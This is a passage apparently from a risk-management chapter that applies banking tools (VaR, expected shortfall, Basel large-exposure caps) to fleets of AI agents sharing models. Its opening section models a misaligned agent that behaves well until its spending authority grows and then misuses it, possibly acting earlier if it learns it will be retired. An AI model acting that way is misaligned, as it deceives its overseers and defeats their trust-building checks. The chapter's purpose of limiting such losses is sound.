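If r is 30%, an agent whose authority doubles each year does better to wait, because 0.7 × 2 is 1.4, which is more than 1. If its authority grows by only 20% a year, it does better to act at once, because 0.7 × 1.2 is 0.84.

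Now suppose the example firm limits new agents to $50,000 for a year, then raises the limit to $200,000 for those with a clean record. For a misaligned agent, 0.7 × 4 is 2.8, so it would wait. The firm would learn nothing about the agent's aims from its clean first year. The lower limit would delay the failure without preventing it, and the firm could then lose $100,000 instead of $25,000.

If the firm never raised the limit, however, the agent would gain nothing by waiting. It would either act while the firm could lose at most $25,000 or, if that was too little to be worthwhile, not act at all. The weak point is therefore raising limits as a reward for good behaviour, more than the limit itself. That practice is hard to give up because agents with more authority are more useful to the firm, and it has few other ways to decide which of them to trust.

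The calculation assumes a very deliberate agent. A misaligned model might have no aims beyond its current task, or might not know that its limit is about to rise. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, which would make a year-long plan difficult to follow. But even without a plan, the effect would be much the same if the agent judged in each session that its authority was still too small to be worth using.

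### Borrowers who choose to default

Economists have studied a human counterpart called strategic default, in which people who can afford to pay default anyway. It became a serious concern after 2007, when falling house prices left millions of Americans owing more on their mortgages than their homes were worth, so walking away could save them money.

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), in *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Default on Mortgages*, used a quarterly survey of 1,000 American households to ask homeowners whether they would walk away from a mortgage they could afford to pay. If the mortgage exceeded the home's value by $50,000, 8.9% said they would. When then asked about a gap of $100,000, 23% of respondents said yes. The share willing to default deliberately rose with the amount to be gained, and the concern is that a misaligned agent would likewise be more likely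 to misuse its authority when it had more to gain.

Guiso and colleagues also explain that a homeowner might keep paying because house prices may recover and it is still possible to default later. Waiting is worth less to people who think they may lose their jobs, since they might have to default anyway, and such people were more willing to walk away at once. The chance r that a firm will replace an agent has a similar effect in the calculation above. If the comparison holds, announcing that a model will soon be retired could lead a misaligned agent to act earlier, while it has less authority.

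Strategic defaulters have reason to pretend they can't pay, so Guiso and colleagues asked respondents about defaulters they knew. By this measure, 26% of defaults were strategic in March 2009 and 35% in September 2010. Later evidence suggests that such estimates were far too high. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, matched mortgage records with bank accounts in data covering 3.2 million borrowers. They compared defaulters who owed more than their homes were worth with defaulters who owed less. The second group can't have defaulted because of negative equity, so something else, such as losing a job, must have caused their defaults.

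Income fell almost identically in both groups before they defaulted. Ganong and Noel estimate from this that only 6% of defaults by borrowers with negative equity were purely strategic, whereas earlier studies had put the share at 30% to 70%. Misfortune alone explained 70% of the defaults, and the other 24% required both misfortune and negative equity. They found little sign of strategic default until a mortgage was more than twice the value of the home.

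The 6% figure is little reassurance about agents. People who walk away from a mortgage have to move house and damage their credit rating, and 82% of respondents in the earlier survey thought doing so was morally wrong. Nobody knows whether anything comparable would restrain a misaligned agent.

Ganong and Noel's method may carry over to AI agents better than their estimate does. A firm could compare the failures of agents that have large budgets with those of agents that do the same work with tiny budgets and so have little to gain from misusing them. If both groups failed at the same rate and after the same kinds of trouble, such as confusing instructions or malicious text in an email, the failures would probably be accidents or attacks. If the agents with large budgets failed more often, and without such trouble beforehand, their authority itself might be the cause. This comparison would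 need many failures, however. Ganong and Noel had records of millions of borrowers, while the example firm assumes that each of its two models would fail once in 2,500 years.

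## Value at risk when many agents share one model

The example firm's 200 agents have an expected loss of $1,640 a year whether they fail one at a time or all at once. To tell these cases apart, the firm has to look at its worst years instead of its average year. Banks do this by modelling what their borrowers have in common and then calculating value at risk (VaR). That works reasonably well for loans, but for agents that share a model, VaR can be zero when the danger is greatest.

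### How banks model borrowers failing together

The formula that turns an average PD of 1% into 14.6% in a very bad year comes from the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who extended a model by the economist Robert Merton. In Merton's model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when its debt falls due. Vasicek's version gives every borrower a score for how its assets fared over the year:

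Score = √R × F + √(1 − R) × e

F is the common factor, roughly the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the square roots give the score the same distribution. R is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores, and it ranges from 0, where the scores are independent, to 1, where they are all the same.

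A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold set by its probability of default (PD). For a PD of 1%, the threshold is −2.326, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 1% of the time.

Now suppose the economy is in the kind of state that comes once in a thousand years, with F at −3.090. If R is 0.2, the economy takes 0.447 × 3.090, or 1.382, off every borrower's score. A borrower now defaults if 0.894 × e is below −2.326 + 1.382, or −0.944, which means that e is below −1.056. That happens 14.6% of the time. In a bank with many small loans, individual luck averages out, so about 14.6% of the loans default. The same steps give the default rate in milder years:

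| State of the economy | F | Share of loans that default |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.5% |
| Poor | −1 | 1.8% |
| Bad | −2 | 5.5% |
| Once in a thousand years | −3.09 | 14.6% |

In an ordinary year, about 0.5% of loans default, half the 1% average, because a few bad years pull the average up. A bank with data only from ordinary years would therefore underestimate its probability of default (PD) by about half. Estimated failure rates for AI agents could be too low for the same reason, since their whole record covers a few years at most.

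The Basel Committee sets the correlation R for banks, based on default records in the G10 countries. For large companies, R ranges from 12% to 24%. It is lower for companies with a high PD, whose problems tend to be specific to them, and higher for bigger companies, which depend more on the wider economy. For a large company with a PD of 1%, the committee's formula gives about 19%. R is 15% for mortgages and 4% for revolving credit, such as credit cards. With a PD of 1%, raising R from 12% to 24% raises the worst-case default rate from 9.0% to 17.6%.

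The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, in the version in force since 2022, still uses risk-weight functions to set capital requirements for loans. The committee chose the 99.9% confidence level partly as a margin for errors in banks' own estimates. It also asks banks for a loss-given-default estimate that reflects a downturn.

Under these rules, the capital required for a loan depends only on that loan, not on what else the bank holds. The committee wanted this simplification because anything else would have been too complex for most banks, and it calibrated the formula to banks whose loans are already well diversified. The simplification would cause trouble for AI agents, because a firm that copied it would hold the same amount of capital for its 150th agent on model A as for its first agent on a new model, although these add very different risks.

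### When the correlation is close to one

Two manufacturers share an economy but have different managers, products and debts. Two agents on one model share every flaw of that model, so their correlation could be far above 24%. With the example firm's PD of 0.04%, Vasicek's formula gives these results for a large fleet:

| Correlation between agents | Share of the fleet that fails in the 99.9% case |
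|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 9.4% |
| 0.95 | 6.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0% |

The share rises with the correlation at first but then falls to zero. At a correlation of 1, either every agent fails or none does. The chance that they all fail is 0.04%, which is less than 0.1%, so the 99.9% case is a year in which no agent fails. Banks rarely have to think about this because their correlations are much lower.

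### VaR and ES at the example firm

An agent that fails at the example firm costs it $20,500, which is the EAD of $41,000 multiplied by the LGD of 50%. Suppose first that all 200 agents fail independently, each with a PD of 0.04%. The number of failures in a year then follows the binomial distribution:

| Failures in a year | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.31% | $0 |
| 1 | 7.39% | $20,500 |
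| 2 | 0.29% | $41,000 |
| 3 or more | 0.008% | $61,500 or more |

About 99.70% of years have at most one failure and 99.99% have at most two, so the 99.9% VaR is the loss from two failures, $41,000. Of the worst 0.1% of years, about 92% have two failures and nearly all the rest have three. The average is 2.08 failures, so ES is about $43,000.

Now suppose that all the agents on a model fail together, but the two models fail independently. A failure of model A costs 150 × $20,500, or $3,075,000, and a failure of model B costs 50 × $20,500, or $1,025,000. The chance that at least one model fails in a given year is 0.08%. The firm therefore loses nothing in 99.92% of years, so its 99.9% VaR is zero.

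Expected shortfall (ES) here is the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, or ten years in 10,000. On average, model A fails in four of those ten, model B fails in another four, and nothing fails in the remaining two. The losses total $16.4 million, so ES is $1.64 million.

| | Agents fail independently | All agents on a model fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1,640 | $1,640 |
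| 99.9% VaR | $41,000 | $0 |
| 99.9% ES | $43,000 | $1,640,000 |

The shared models have an expected shortfall (ES) 38 times that of the independent agents, but a lower value at risk (VaR). A manager who has to meet a VaR limit would therefore have a reason to move independent agents onto a shared model.

Adding up separate VaRs can also understate the total risk. If each model's PD were 0.06% instead of 0.04%, either model alone would still have a VaR of zero, because 0.06% is less than 0.1%. But the chance that at least one fails would be 0.12%, and the VaR of the whole fleet would be $1,025,000. Two teams could each correctly report a VaR of zero while the firm was exposed to a loss of over $1 million. This can happen because VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a whole can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. ES is subadditive. Here it would be $1.85 million for model A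 and $0.62 million for model B, but only $2.26 million for both together.

ES has a weakness of its own, which appears if the firm divides its agents equally among different numbers of models. Each model again has a PD of 0.04% and fails independently of the others:

| Number of models | Loss if one model fails | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,100,000 | $0 | $1,640,000 |
| 2 | $2,050,000 | $0 | $1,640,000 |
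| 4 | $1,025,000 | $1,025,000 | $1,026,000 |
| 10 | $410,000 | $410,000 | $413,000 |
| 200 | $20,500 | $41,000 | $43,000 |

Going from two models to four is an improvement, and ES falls as it should, but VaR rises from zero to over $1 million. However, ES is the same for one model as for two, even though the second model halves the loss from a single failure. As long as failures happen in less than 0.1% of years, every loss lies in the worst 0.1%, so ES is 1,000 times the expected loss and adds no information to it. At 99.99% confidence, ES would be $4.1 million for one model and about $2.05 million for two, but the firm would have to rely on its estimates of even rarer events.

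The table also probably makes extra models look more useful than they are, because different models make some of the same errors.

### A floor that more agents cannot lower

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result as their Theorem 2.4. They divide each agent's loss into two parts. One part comes from a common shock, which strikes with probability p and costs an average of M per agent. The other part is independent of the shock and of the other agents, and averages μ. As the fleet grows, the ES of the loss per agent approaches:

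Floor = M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here τ is the confidence level, such as 99.9%, and the formula holds if p is no greater than 1 − τ. The expected loss per agent is M × p + μ, which is lower than the floor unless the shock is impossible.

Nagaraj and Lee set M to 1, p to 3%, μ to 0.15 and τ to 95%. In a very large fleet, the agents' independent losses average out to almost exactly 0.15, so the loss per agent is 0.15 in the 97% of cases without a shock and 1.15 in the 3% with one. The worst 5% of cases consist of that 3% and another 2% without a shock, so ES, their average loss, is (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5, or 0.75. The expected loss is 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an ES of 0.752, and more agents would not bring it below 0.75. Without the common shock, ES would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

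If the example firm ran all its agents on one model, M would be $20,500, p would be 0.04% and μ would be zero. The floor would then be $8,200 per agent, or $1.64 million for 200 agents, the same total as before. With 2,000 agents, ES would still be $8,200 per agent, for a total of $16.4 million. If the agents failed independently, ES per agent would fall from about $213 to about $53 as the fleet grew from 200 to 2,000.

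Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the mathematics comes from credit models like Vasicek's. The theorem follows directly from the assumption that some shock can hit the whole fleet, and it doesn't show how likely such a shock is. It is useful in practice as a warning that running thousands of agents protects a firm only from losses the agents don't share. A firm may overlook this because each agent is a tiny part of the whole, much as a bank may feel safe because it holds thousands of small loans.

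### How much diversification is left

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of 256 agents and calculated the capital each agent would need at the 99% level. The figures leave out irreversible transfers.

| | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent on its own | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 |
| Expected loss, for comparison | $59 |

Each agent in a fleet that shares one model costs about five times as much to cover as one in a fleet of independent agents. It still needs 65% less capital than the $2,245 required for an agent on its own, so the shared fleet keeps most of the benefit of diversification. Nagaraj and Lee's figures therefore don't support their conclusion that such a fleet earns essentially no credit for diversification.

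This is probably because the simulated agents were far from perfectly correlated. In the chapter's main simulation, attacks affect 3% of sessions and the correlation is 0.55. With these values, Vasicek's formula predicts that about 41% of a large fleet is under attack at the 99th percentile, which leaves more than half of the agents working normally.

Whether real agents resemble this simulation depends on what goes wrong. If a model update makes every agent misread dates, the correlation will be close to 1. If an attacker can manipulate the model through emails, only the agents that receive those emails are affected, and some of them may have too little authority to do harm. If the model has hidden aims, the correlation could be anywhere in between, since its agents might each wait for a different opportunity or all respond to the same one.

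### Agents that copy or infect one another

Agents can fail together even if they run on different models. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that respond to one another, each adding a fraction of the other agents' average harm to its own. For example, an agent might approve a doubtful payment because other agents have approved similar ones. If that fraction is 50%, the fleet's losses double. But if the fraction is constant and there is no common shock, a large fleet's losses are still predictable, though higher.

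The result changes if agents copy one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the fraction that copy is 10% in normal conditions and 60% under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average loss per agent is 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.375 under stress. The 95% expected shortfall (ES) is therefore 0.292, well above the expected loss of 0.173, and adding agents does not reduce it. Giving every agent a different model doesn't help, because the agents never had a model in common. Dividing them into groups that face stress at different times narrows the gap between ES and the expected loss, but slowly as the number of groups grows. About a tenth of the gap remains even with 64 groups.

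Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that is mildly reassuring about copying in general. Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test previously run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. However, models told to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. Nobody has yet repeated the test under stress, such as tight deadlines or conflicting information.

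A failure may also spread from agent to agent, perhaps through a shared password. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the spread depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. An outbreak dies out if that number is below one, but above one it can take over much of the fleet, reaching 31% at 1.2. An agent may also persuade another to take a harmful action without any technical flaw. If persuasion adds 0.4 to a fleet's 0.8 from technical routes, the total is 1.2, even though the fleet would seem safe on technical routes alone. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent that has only been persuaded can also spread the technical flaw, which may not be true.

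### What happened to VaR in banking

VaR became banks' main measure of trading risk from the early 1990s, but the crisis of 2007–2009 damaged its reputation. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily VaR of five large US banks with their actual trading results. Each bank's VaR was the loss it expected to exceed on 1% of days, or two or three days a year.

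Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded their VaR, which was roughly twice as high as it needed to be. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, on 5% at a fourth, and on 10%, or about 25 trading days a year, at the fifth. These days also came in clusters, which left the banks less time to recover between them.

Over the whole period, however, losses at four of the five banks exceeded their VaR at a rate not significantly different from 1%. VaR was about right on average, but it was too high in calm markets and too low in the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the comparison in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* and found that VaR was too high again after the crisis.

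The banks had estimated VaR from the previous one to five years of market data, so when the crisis began, most of their data came from calm markets. Trading losses changed daily, but VaR took months to adjust. O'Brien and Szerszen found that a method which gave more weight to recent volatility did better, although it still underestimated the risk and overreacted to large one-day losses. A similar method would be little help to a firm whose agents share a model, because the first sign of trouble could be the failure of all the agents.

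In 2009 the Basel Committee added a version of value at risk for stressed markets, and in 2016 it replaced both measures with expected shortfall for trading risk (Basel Committee, 2016). Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) gives the reasons. The old measures ignored any loss with a probability below 1%, which encouraged banks to take positions that were safe in normal conditions but could cause huge losses in rare ones. They also used past correlations to offset losses in one market against gains in another, and those offsets disappeared in the financial crisis.

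The new rules use the 97.5% expected shortfall (ES), the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, which the committee considers roughly equal to the old 99% VaR. For losses that follow a bell curve, the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. The two measures differ more when rare losses are very large. For the example firm's shared models, the 99% VaR is zero and the 97.5% ES is $65,600.

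The rules also limit how much credit a bank gets for diversification. A bank calculates ES once with the offsets between different kinds of risk and once without them, and uses the average. A firm unsure whether its models would fail independently could do something similar. With a PD of 0.06% for each model, it would average $2.26 million and $2.46 million to get $2.36 million.

The switch from VaR to expected shortfall (ES) applied only to trading, and capital for loans still depends on the 99.9% VaR. Using VaR is defensible for a bank with thousands of small borrowers and moderate correlations, but a firm whose agents share a model is more like a trading desk. The Delegation Risk Framework also recommends ES over VaR for AI systems.

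### ES still needs a probability

ES avoids VaR's worst mistake, but it is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it. O'Brien and Szerszen found that their ES estimates were close to the banks' actual losses before the crisis and too low during it. ES also needs more data than VaR for the same accuracy, because it depends on the size of the rarest losses.

The example firm's ES depends heavily on the assumed PD of 0.04%. If the true PD of each model were 0.004%, ES would be $164,000 instead of $1.64 million. If it were 0.4%, ES would be about $3.1 million. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a firm may have seen one fleet-wide failure in its history or none, so PD is both the most important number and the hardest to estimate. They recommend trying a range of PDs and checking how much the results change.

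If a bank has too few real prices for a particular risk, the Basel Committee doesn't let it include that risk in its expected shortfall (ES) model. One way for a risk to qualify is to have at least 100 real prices from the past 12 months. For a risk that doesn't qualify, the bank has to run a stress test, in which it assumes a severe event and calculates the loss.

The failure of a shared model would fall far short of qualifying. The equivalent stress test for the example firm assumes that model A fails, which costs $3,075,000, or that both models fail, which costs $4.1 million. Both amounts are below the $10 million that the firm can absorb, and neither depends on the PD. Even with an LGD of 75%, the loss from both models failing would be $6.15 million, still within the limit. But the stress test can't help the firm decide how much to spend on preventing such a failure, because that depends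 on how likely the failure is.

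## Large-exposure limits applied to AI models

The stress test gives the size of a loss without a probability, but it doesn't limit that size. Bank supervisors do, because concentrated lending has ruined banks. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2013) cites Johnson Matthey Bankers in Britain in 1984 and the Korean banking crisis of the late 1990s as examples. The committee's *Final standard for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014) took effect in 2019.

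### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee's standard has two thresholds besides the 25% cap and the 10% reporting line. All four are shares of Tier 1 capital:

| Exposure to one borrower or group | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | Check whether the borrower has economic ties to others |
| 10% or more | Report the exposure to its supervisor |
| Above 15% | Reduce it, if both are among the world's most systemically important banks |
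| Above 25% | Reduce it, whoever the borrower is |

The 15% limit is stricter because the failure of one giant bank can spread to the others. Governments are exempt from the limits altogether.

Exposure includes unused credit, of which the bank must count at least 10%. The bank can subtract financial collateral, such as cash, but not machinery or buildings. The small manufacturer's $800,000 would therefore count in full, even though the bank expects to recover 60% of it by selling machines.

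The large-exposure limit makes no adjustment for how risky the borrower is, which is one reason Open Risk Manual's *Large Exposures Framework* calls it rather arbitrary. The criticism is fair for banks, which have usable estimates of the probability of default (PD) that the limit doesn't take into account. For AI agents, though, this is the limit's main advantage, because a firm can apply the same cap without knowing whether a model's PD is 0.004% or 0.4%.

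### The example firm under a 25% cap

The example firm has no Tier 1 capital, so the $10 million it can absorb takes its place. Each agent's exposure at default (EAD) is $41,000, as before.

| Exposure | Amount | Share of $10 million | Under a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $41,000 | 0.41% | Passes |
| 50 agents on model B | $2.05 million | 20.5% | Passes |
| 150 agents on model A | $6.15 million | 61.5% | Fails |

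All 200 agents pass easily when the firm checks them one at a time. The problem appears only when the firm adds up their exposure by model. A cap of $2.5 million allows 60 agents per model, so the firm would need at least four models. With 50 agents on each, its maximum loss from the failure of one model, after recoveries, would fall from $3,075,000 to $1,025,000.

The firm could also keep its two models and delegate less authority. If it lowered the limit for agents on model A from $50,000 to $19,500, each would have an EAD of $16,600, and the total for all 150 would be $2.49 million.

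The cap still depends on a guess, which is how much unused authority a failing agent would use. That guess made a fairly small difference to the expected loss, but here it can decide the result:

| Share of unused authority used | EAD per agent | Agents allowed per model | Models needed for 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the Basel minimum) | $9,500 | 263 | 1 |
| 48% | $26,600 | 93 | 3 |
| 80% | $41,000 | 60 | 4 |
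| 100% | $50,000 | 50 | 4 |

At the Basel minimum, a firm could run its whole fleet on one model. A firm that wants the cap to have any effect should probably count the full limit, which adds no burden here.

The example firm can absorb $10 million in losses and its entire fleet has an EAD of $8.2 million, so it could survive every agent failing at once with nothing recovered. The cap therefore only preserves room for other losses. A bank lends out many times its capital, so it could not survive all its loans defaulting with nothing recovered. If the firm grew to 2,000 agents and could still absorb only $10 million, it would need 34 models to stay within the cap. Nobody could find 34 capable models that fail separately, so in practice the cap would limit how much authority the firm delegated.

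### When two models count as one borrower

The Basel rules define when borrowers count as connected. The control test is met, for example, when one company owns more than half of another's voting rights. The economic test covers, among other cases, a company that gets at least half its income from another, two companies that depend on the same funding source and couldn't replace it, and two companies where the insolvency of one is likely to be associated with the insolvency of the other.

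Agents that run on the same model clearly belong in the same group. Agents on two models from the same developer probably do too, since the developer trains both models and can change both. If models A and B shared a developer, the example firm's exposure to that developer would be 82% of what it can absorb.

The Basel Committee's rules on investment funds suggest how to handle other shared suppliers. A bank that invests in several funds run by one manager may have to add those investments together, because a dishonest manager could damage all the funds. If the bank thinks several outside parties could cause losses, it counts the investment towards its exposure to each of them. An agent's $41,000 could likewise count towards separate 25% limits for its model, the model's developer and the cloud company that hosts the model.

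Firms also buy agents inside other companies' software and may not know which model those agents run on. Banks face a similar problem with funds whose holdings they can't see. If a bank's stake in such a fund is above 0.25% of the bank's capital, the bank must pool it with all its other stakes of this kind and treat them as loans to a single "unknown client". For the example firm, the 0.25% threshold is $25,000, which every agent exceeds. The firm could therefore run at most 60 agents on undisclosed models, so it would have a good reason to ask its suppliers which models they use.

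A bank can treat two related borrowers as separate if it shows that one could survive the other's failure by finding new business partners or funding in time. A firm that could move its agents to another model within an hour could reasonably make the same argument about outages, but not about money the agents have already sent, because switching models doesn't bring it back.

For models from unrelated developers, the test is whether one would be likely to fail if the other did. There is no record of such failures, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of how often different models make the same mistakes.

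### How often different models make the same mistakes

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compares 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this excess is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

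Having the same developer raised agreement by only 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, so a firm that had split its agents between them would have thought it was diversified.

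More recent models look no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with reference labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested three of Google's Gemini models. Across all six models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so using different developers did not make errors more independent in this test.

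Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent models:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For the three models with a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) applies the same formula to seven models with a correlation of 0.285 and gets about 2.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds a correlation of 0.77, for which the formula gives about 1.2. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

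Results for code are more encouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of three or five programs vote on each output. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% to 27% for groups from a single model.

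Overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, but the overlap score also tends to rise with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for a firm that relies on several models, because the firm would most need them to differ in unusual situations.

The studies disagree about whether better models are more alike. Kim and colleagues found that they are, as did Hossain and colleagues. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker ones tended to fail on the same tests. The difference may come from the task, because there are far more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice question.

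Research suggests that a developer's name is a poor guide to which models will make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives likely reasons for similarities across developers: they train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models or on each other's outputs, and test against the same benchmarks.

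### From shared mistakes to shared misalignment

Suppose the failures of the example firm's two models had a correlation of 0.42, like the errors of judges from different developers. Model B's chance of failing in a year when model A failed would then be 42%, compared with 0.04% if their failures were independent.

Adding models would then help much less than the cap implies. By the formula above, four models would be worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models would be worth more than 2.4.

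The Basel rules have no good way to handle two models with a 42% chance of failing together, because a bank must either count two borrowers as one or treat them as unrelated. The stricter 15% limit for giant banks offers a compromise. It would allow the example firm 36 agents per model, so the firm would need six models. If two of them failed together, about $2.8 million would be at stake, compared with $4.1 million if the firm had four.

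But the 0.42 may not apply to defaults by agents. Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to very different tasks, and misusing a spending limit is certainly different from judging answers. A wrong answer shows what a model can't do, whereas an agent defaults when it uses its authority against its user's intent.

The strength of the evidence seems to depend on the kind of failure. It is fairly direct for honest mistakes. It is suggestive for hijacking, since models with the same blind spots may fall for the same malicious email, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that tricks that get past one model can work on others. It shows very little about hidden aims. Two models could be ignorant of the same facts but have learned different aims from different training, or they could disagree about trivia but have picked up the same bad aim because their developers rewarded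 the same kind of behaviour.

Hossain and colleagues repeated their test on 300 pairs of responses from a dataset about safety, and the correlation among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.60. The models were still only choosing between two pieces of text, so this is weaker evidence about misalignment than it may seem. A better test would give many models the same opportunity to misuse real authority and record which ones took it. Until someone has done that on a large scale, a cautious firm should assume that models from different developers overlap by an unknown amount.

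### Limits in use and limits proposed

Most limits on agents apply to one action at a time. The best-developed example is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. As Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes it, the system checks the agent's identity against a register and compares each proposed action with the institution's rulebook. It then blocks the action, sends it to a person, carries it out, or lets it through but flags it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records every decision.

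SAFR is voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what such guidance will contain. Fintech News Singapore lists Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC among the companies that supplied examples of its use.

Checking actions one by one can miss a large total. Suppose the example firm required a person to approve any payment above $10,000. The 150 agents on model A could each make four payments of exactly $10,000 and stay within their $50,000 limits. Together they would send out $6 million without anyone's approval.

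The firm could use SAFR's parts to prevent this. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, mentions exposure limits among the rules that an institution can put in its rulebook. If the register also recorded each agent's model, the firm could add a rule that stops payments once the unreviewed commitments of all agents on model A reach $2.5 million. Those agents normally have only $750,000 outstanding in total, so the rule would rarely stop a payment. The firm could then stay under the 25% cap without buying new models or cutting any agent's limit. The rule would work only if no agent could bypass the checkpoint and the checkpoint didn't itself rely on model A.

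Other limits add up spending, but not by model:

- The payments company Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month with any one provider by default, according to sysdesign-wiki, a site of notes on software design. There is no total across providers, so an agent that used ten of them could spend $1,000.
- King Yew C, an individual who responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, proposed a cap on each transaction and another on the total over a period. This would catch one agent making many small payments, but not 150 agents making a few each.

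Regulators have noticed the shared-model problem but haven't quantified it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) took comments until 22 July on its draft practices for using AI, which it doesn't intend as an international standard. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, one of the practices is that financial institutions should manage concentration risk when they buy AI from others. An IMF note on AI agents in payments lists correlated behaviour among the risks. Nagaraj and Lee go furthest, arguing that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur, because monitoring can't remove the risk of a common shock, but they don't propose a figure. So far, no rule in finance or elsewhere seems to cap how much authority a firm may give to agents that run on one model.

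### What spreading authority costs

The most obvious drawback of limiting reliance on any one model is that the third- and fourth-best models are worse than the best one. In *Wavering Oracles*, the most accurate of the seven models answered 95.3% of questions correctly, while the most common answer among all seven was correct only 88.6% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if models' errors were independent, the best group would be the most accurate models, so only correlation gives a reason to include a weaker one. Weaker models may be the ones whose errors are more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

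Because the cap ignores PD, it can lead a firm to use models that are more likely to fail. Suppose the example firm moved 100 agents from model A to two new models, each ten times as likely to fail. The firm would pass the 25% test, and its largest loss from a single model would fall by two-thirds. But its expected loss would rise from $1,640 to $9,020 a year, and the chance of at least one model failing in a given year would rise from 0.08% to about 0.9%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a $3 million loss would harm the firm. A firm should at least require every model to meet a minimum standard before considering how many models it uses.

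Each new supplier also brings passwords, updates and staff with access, all of which the firm has to secure. If the agents exchange messages or share credentials, an attacker who gets in through the weakest model may reach the others, so using four models can be less safe than using two.

Splitting up authority limits losses of money because only one agent controls each dollar, but it doesn't limit leaks of information. If the firm gives agents on four models access to the same customer database, each of the four can leak all of it. The firm would have to divide the database itself, so that each model had access to only a quarter of the customers' records. Even then, a 25% limit would have no base to be measured against, because nobody has a figure for how many leaked medical records a firm, or its patients, can absorb.

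A cap on each firm's exposure does little to limit society's exposure. If 1,000 firms like this one each put 50 agents on each of the same four models, every firm would comply, but the failure of one model would still affect 50,000 agents across all 1,000 firms on the same day, with $2.05 billion at stake. A regulator could cap each model's use across the whole economy, but it would have to set the cap as a share of some amount. For a bank, that amount is the capital recorded in its accounts. For a firm, it can be the loss its owners decide they are prepared to bear. A society has no such account and no obvious way to agree on the amount.

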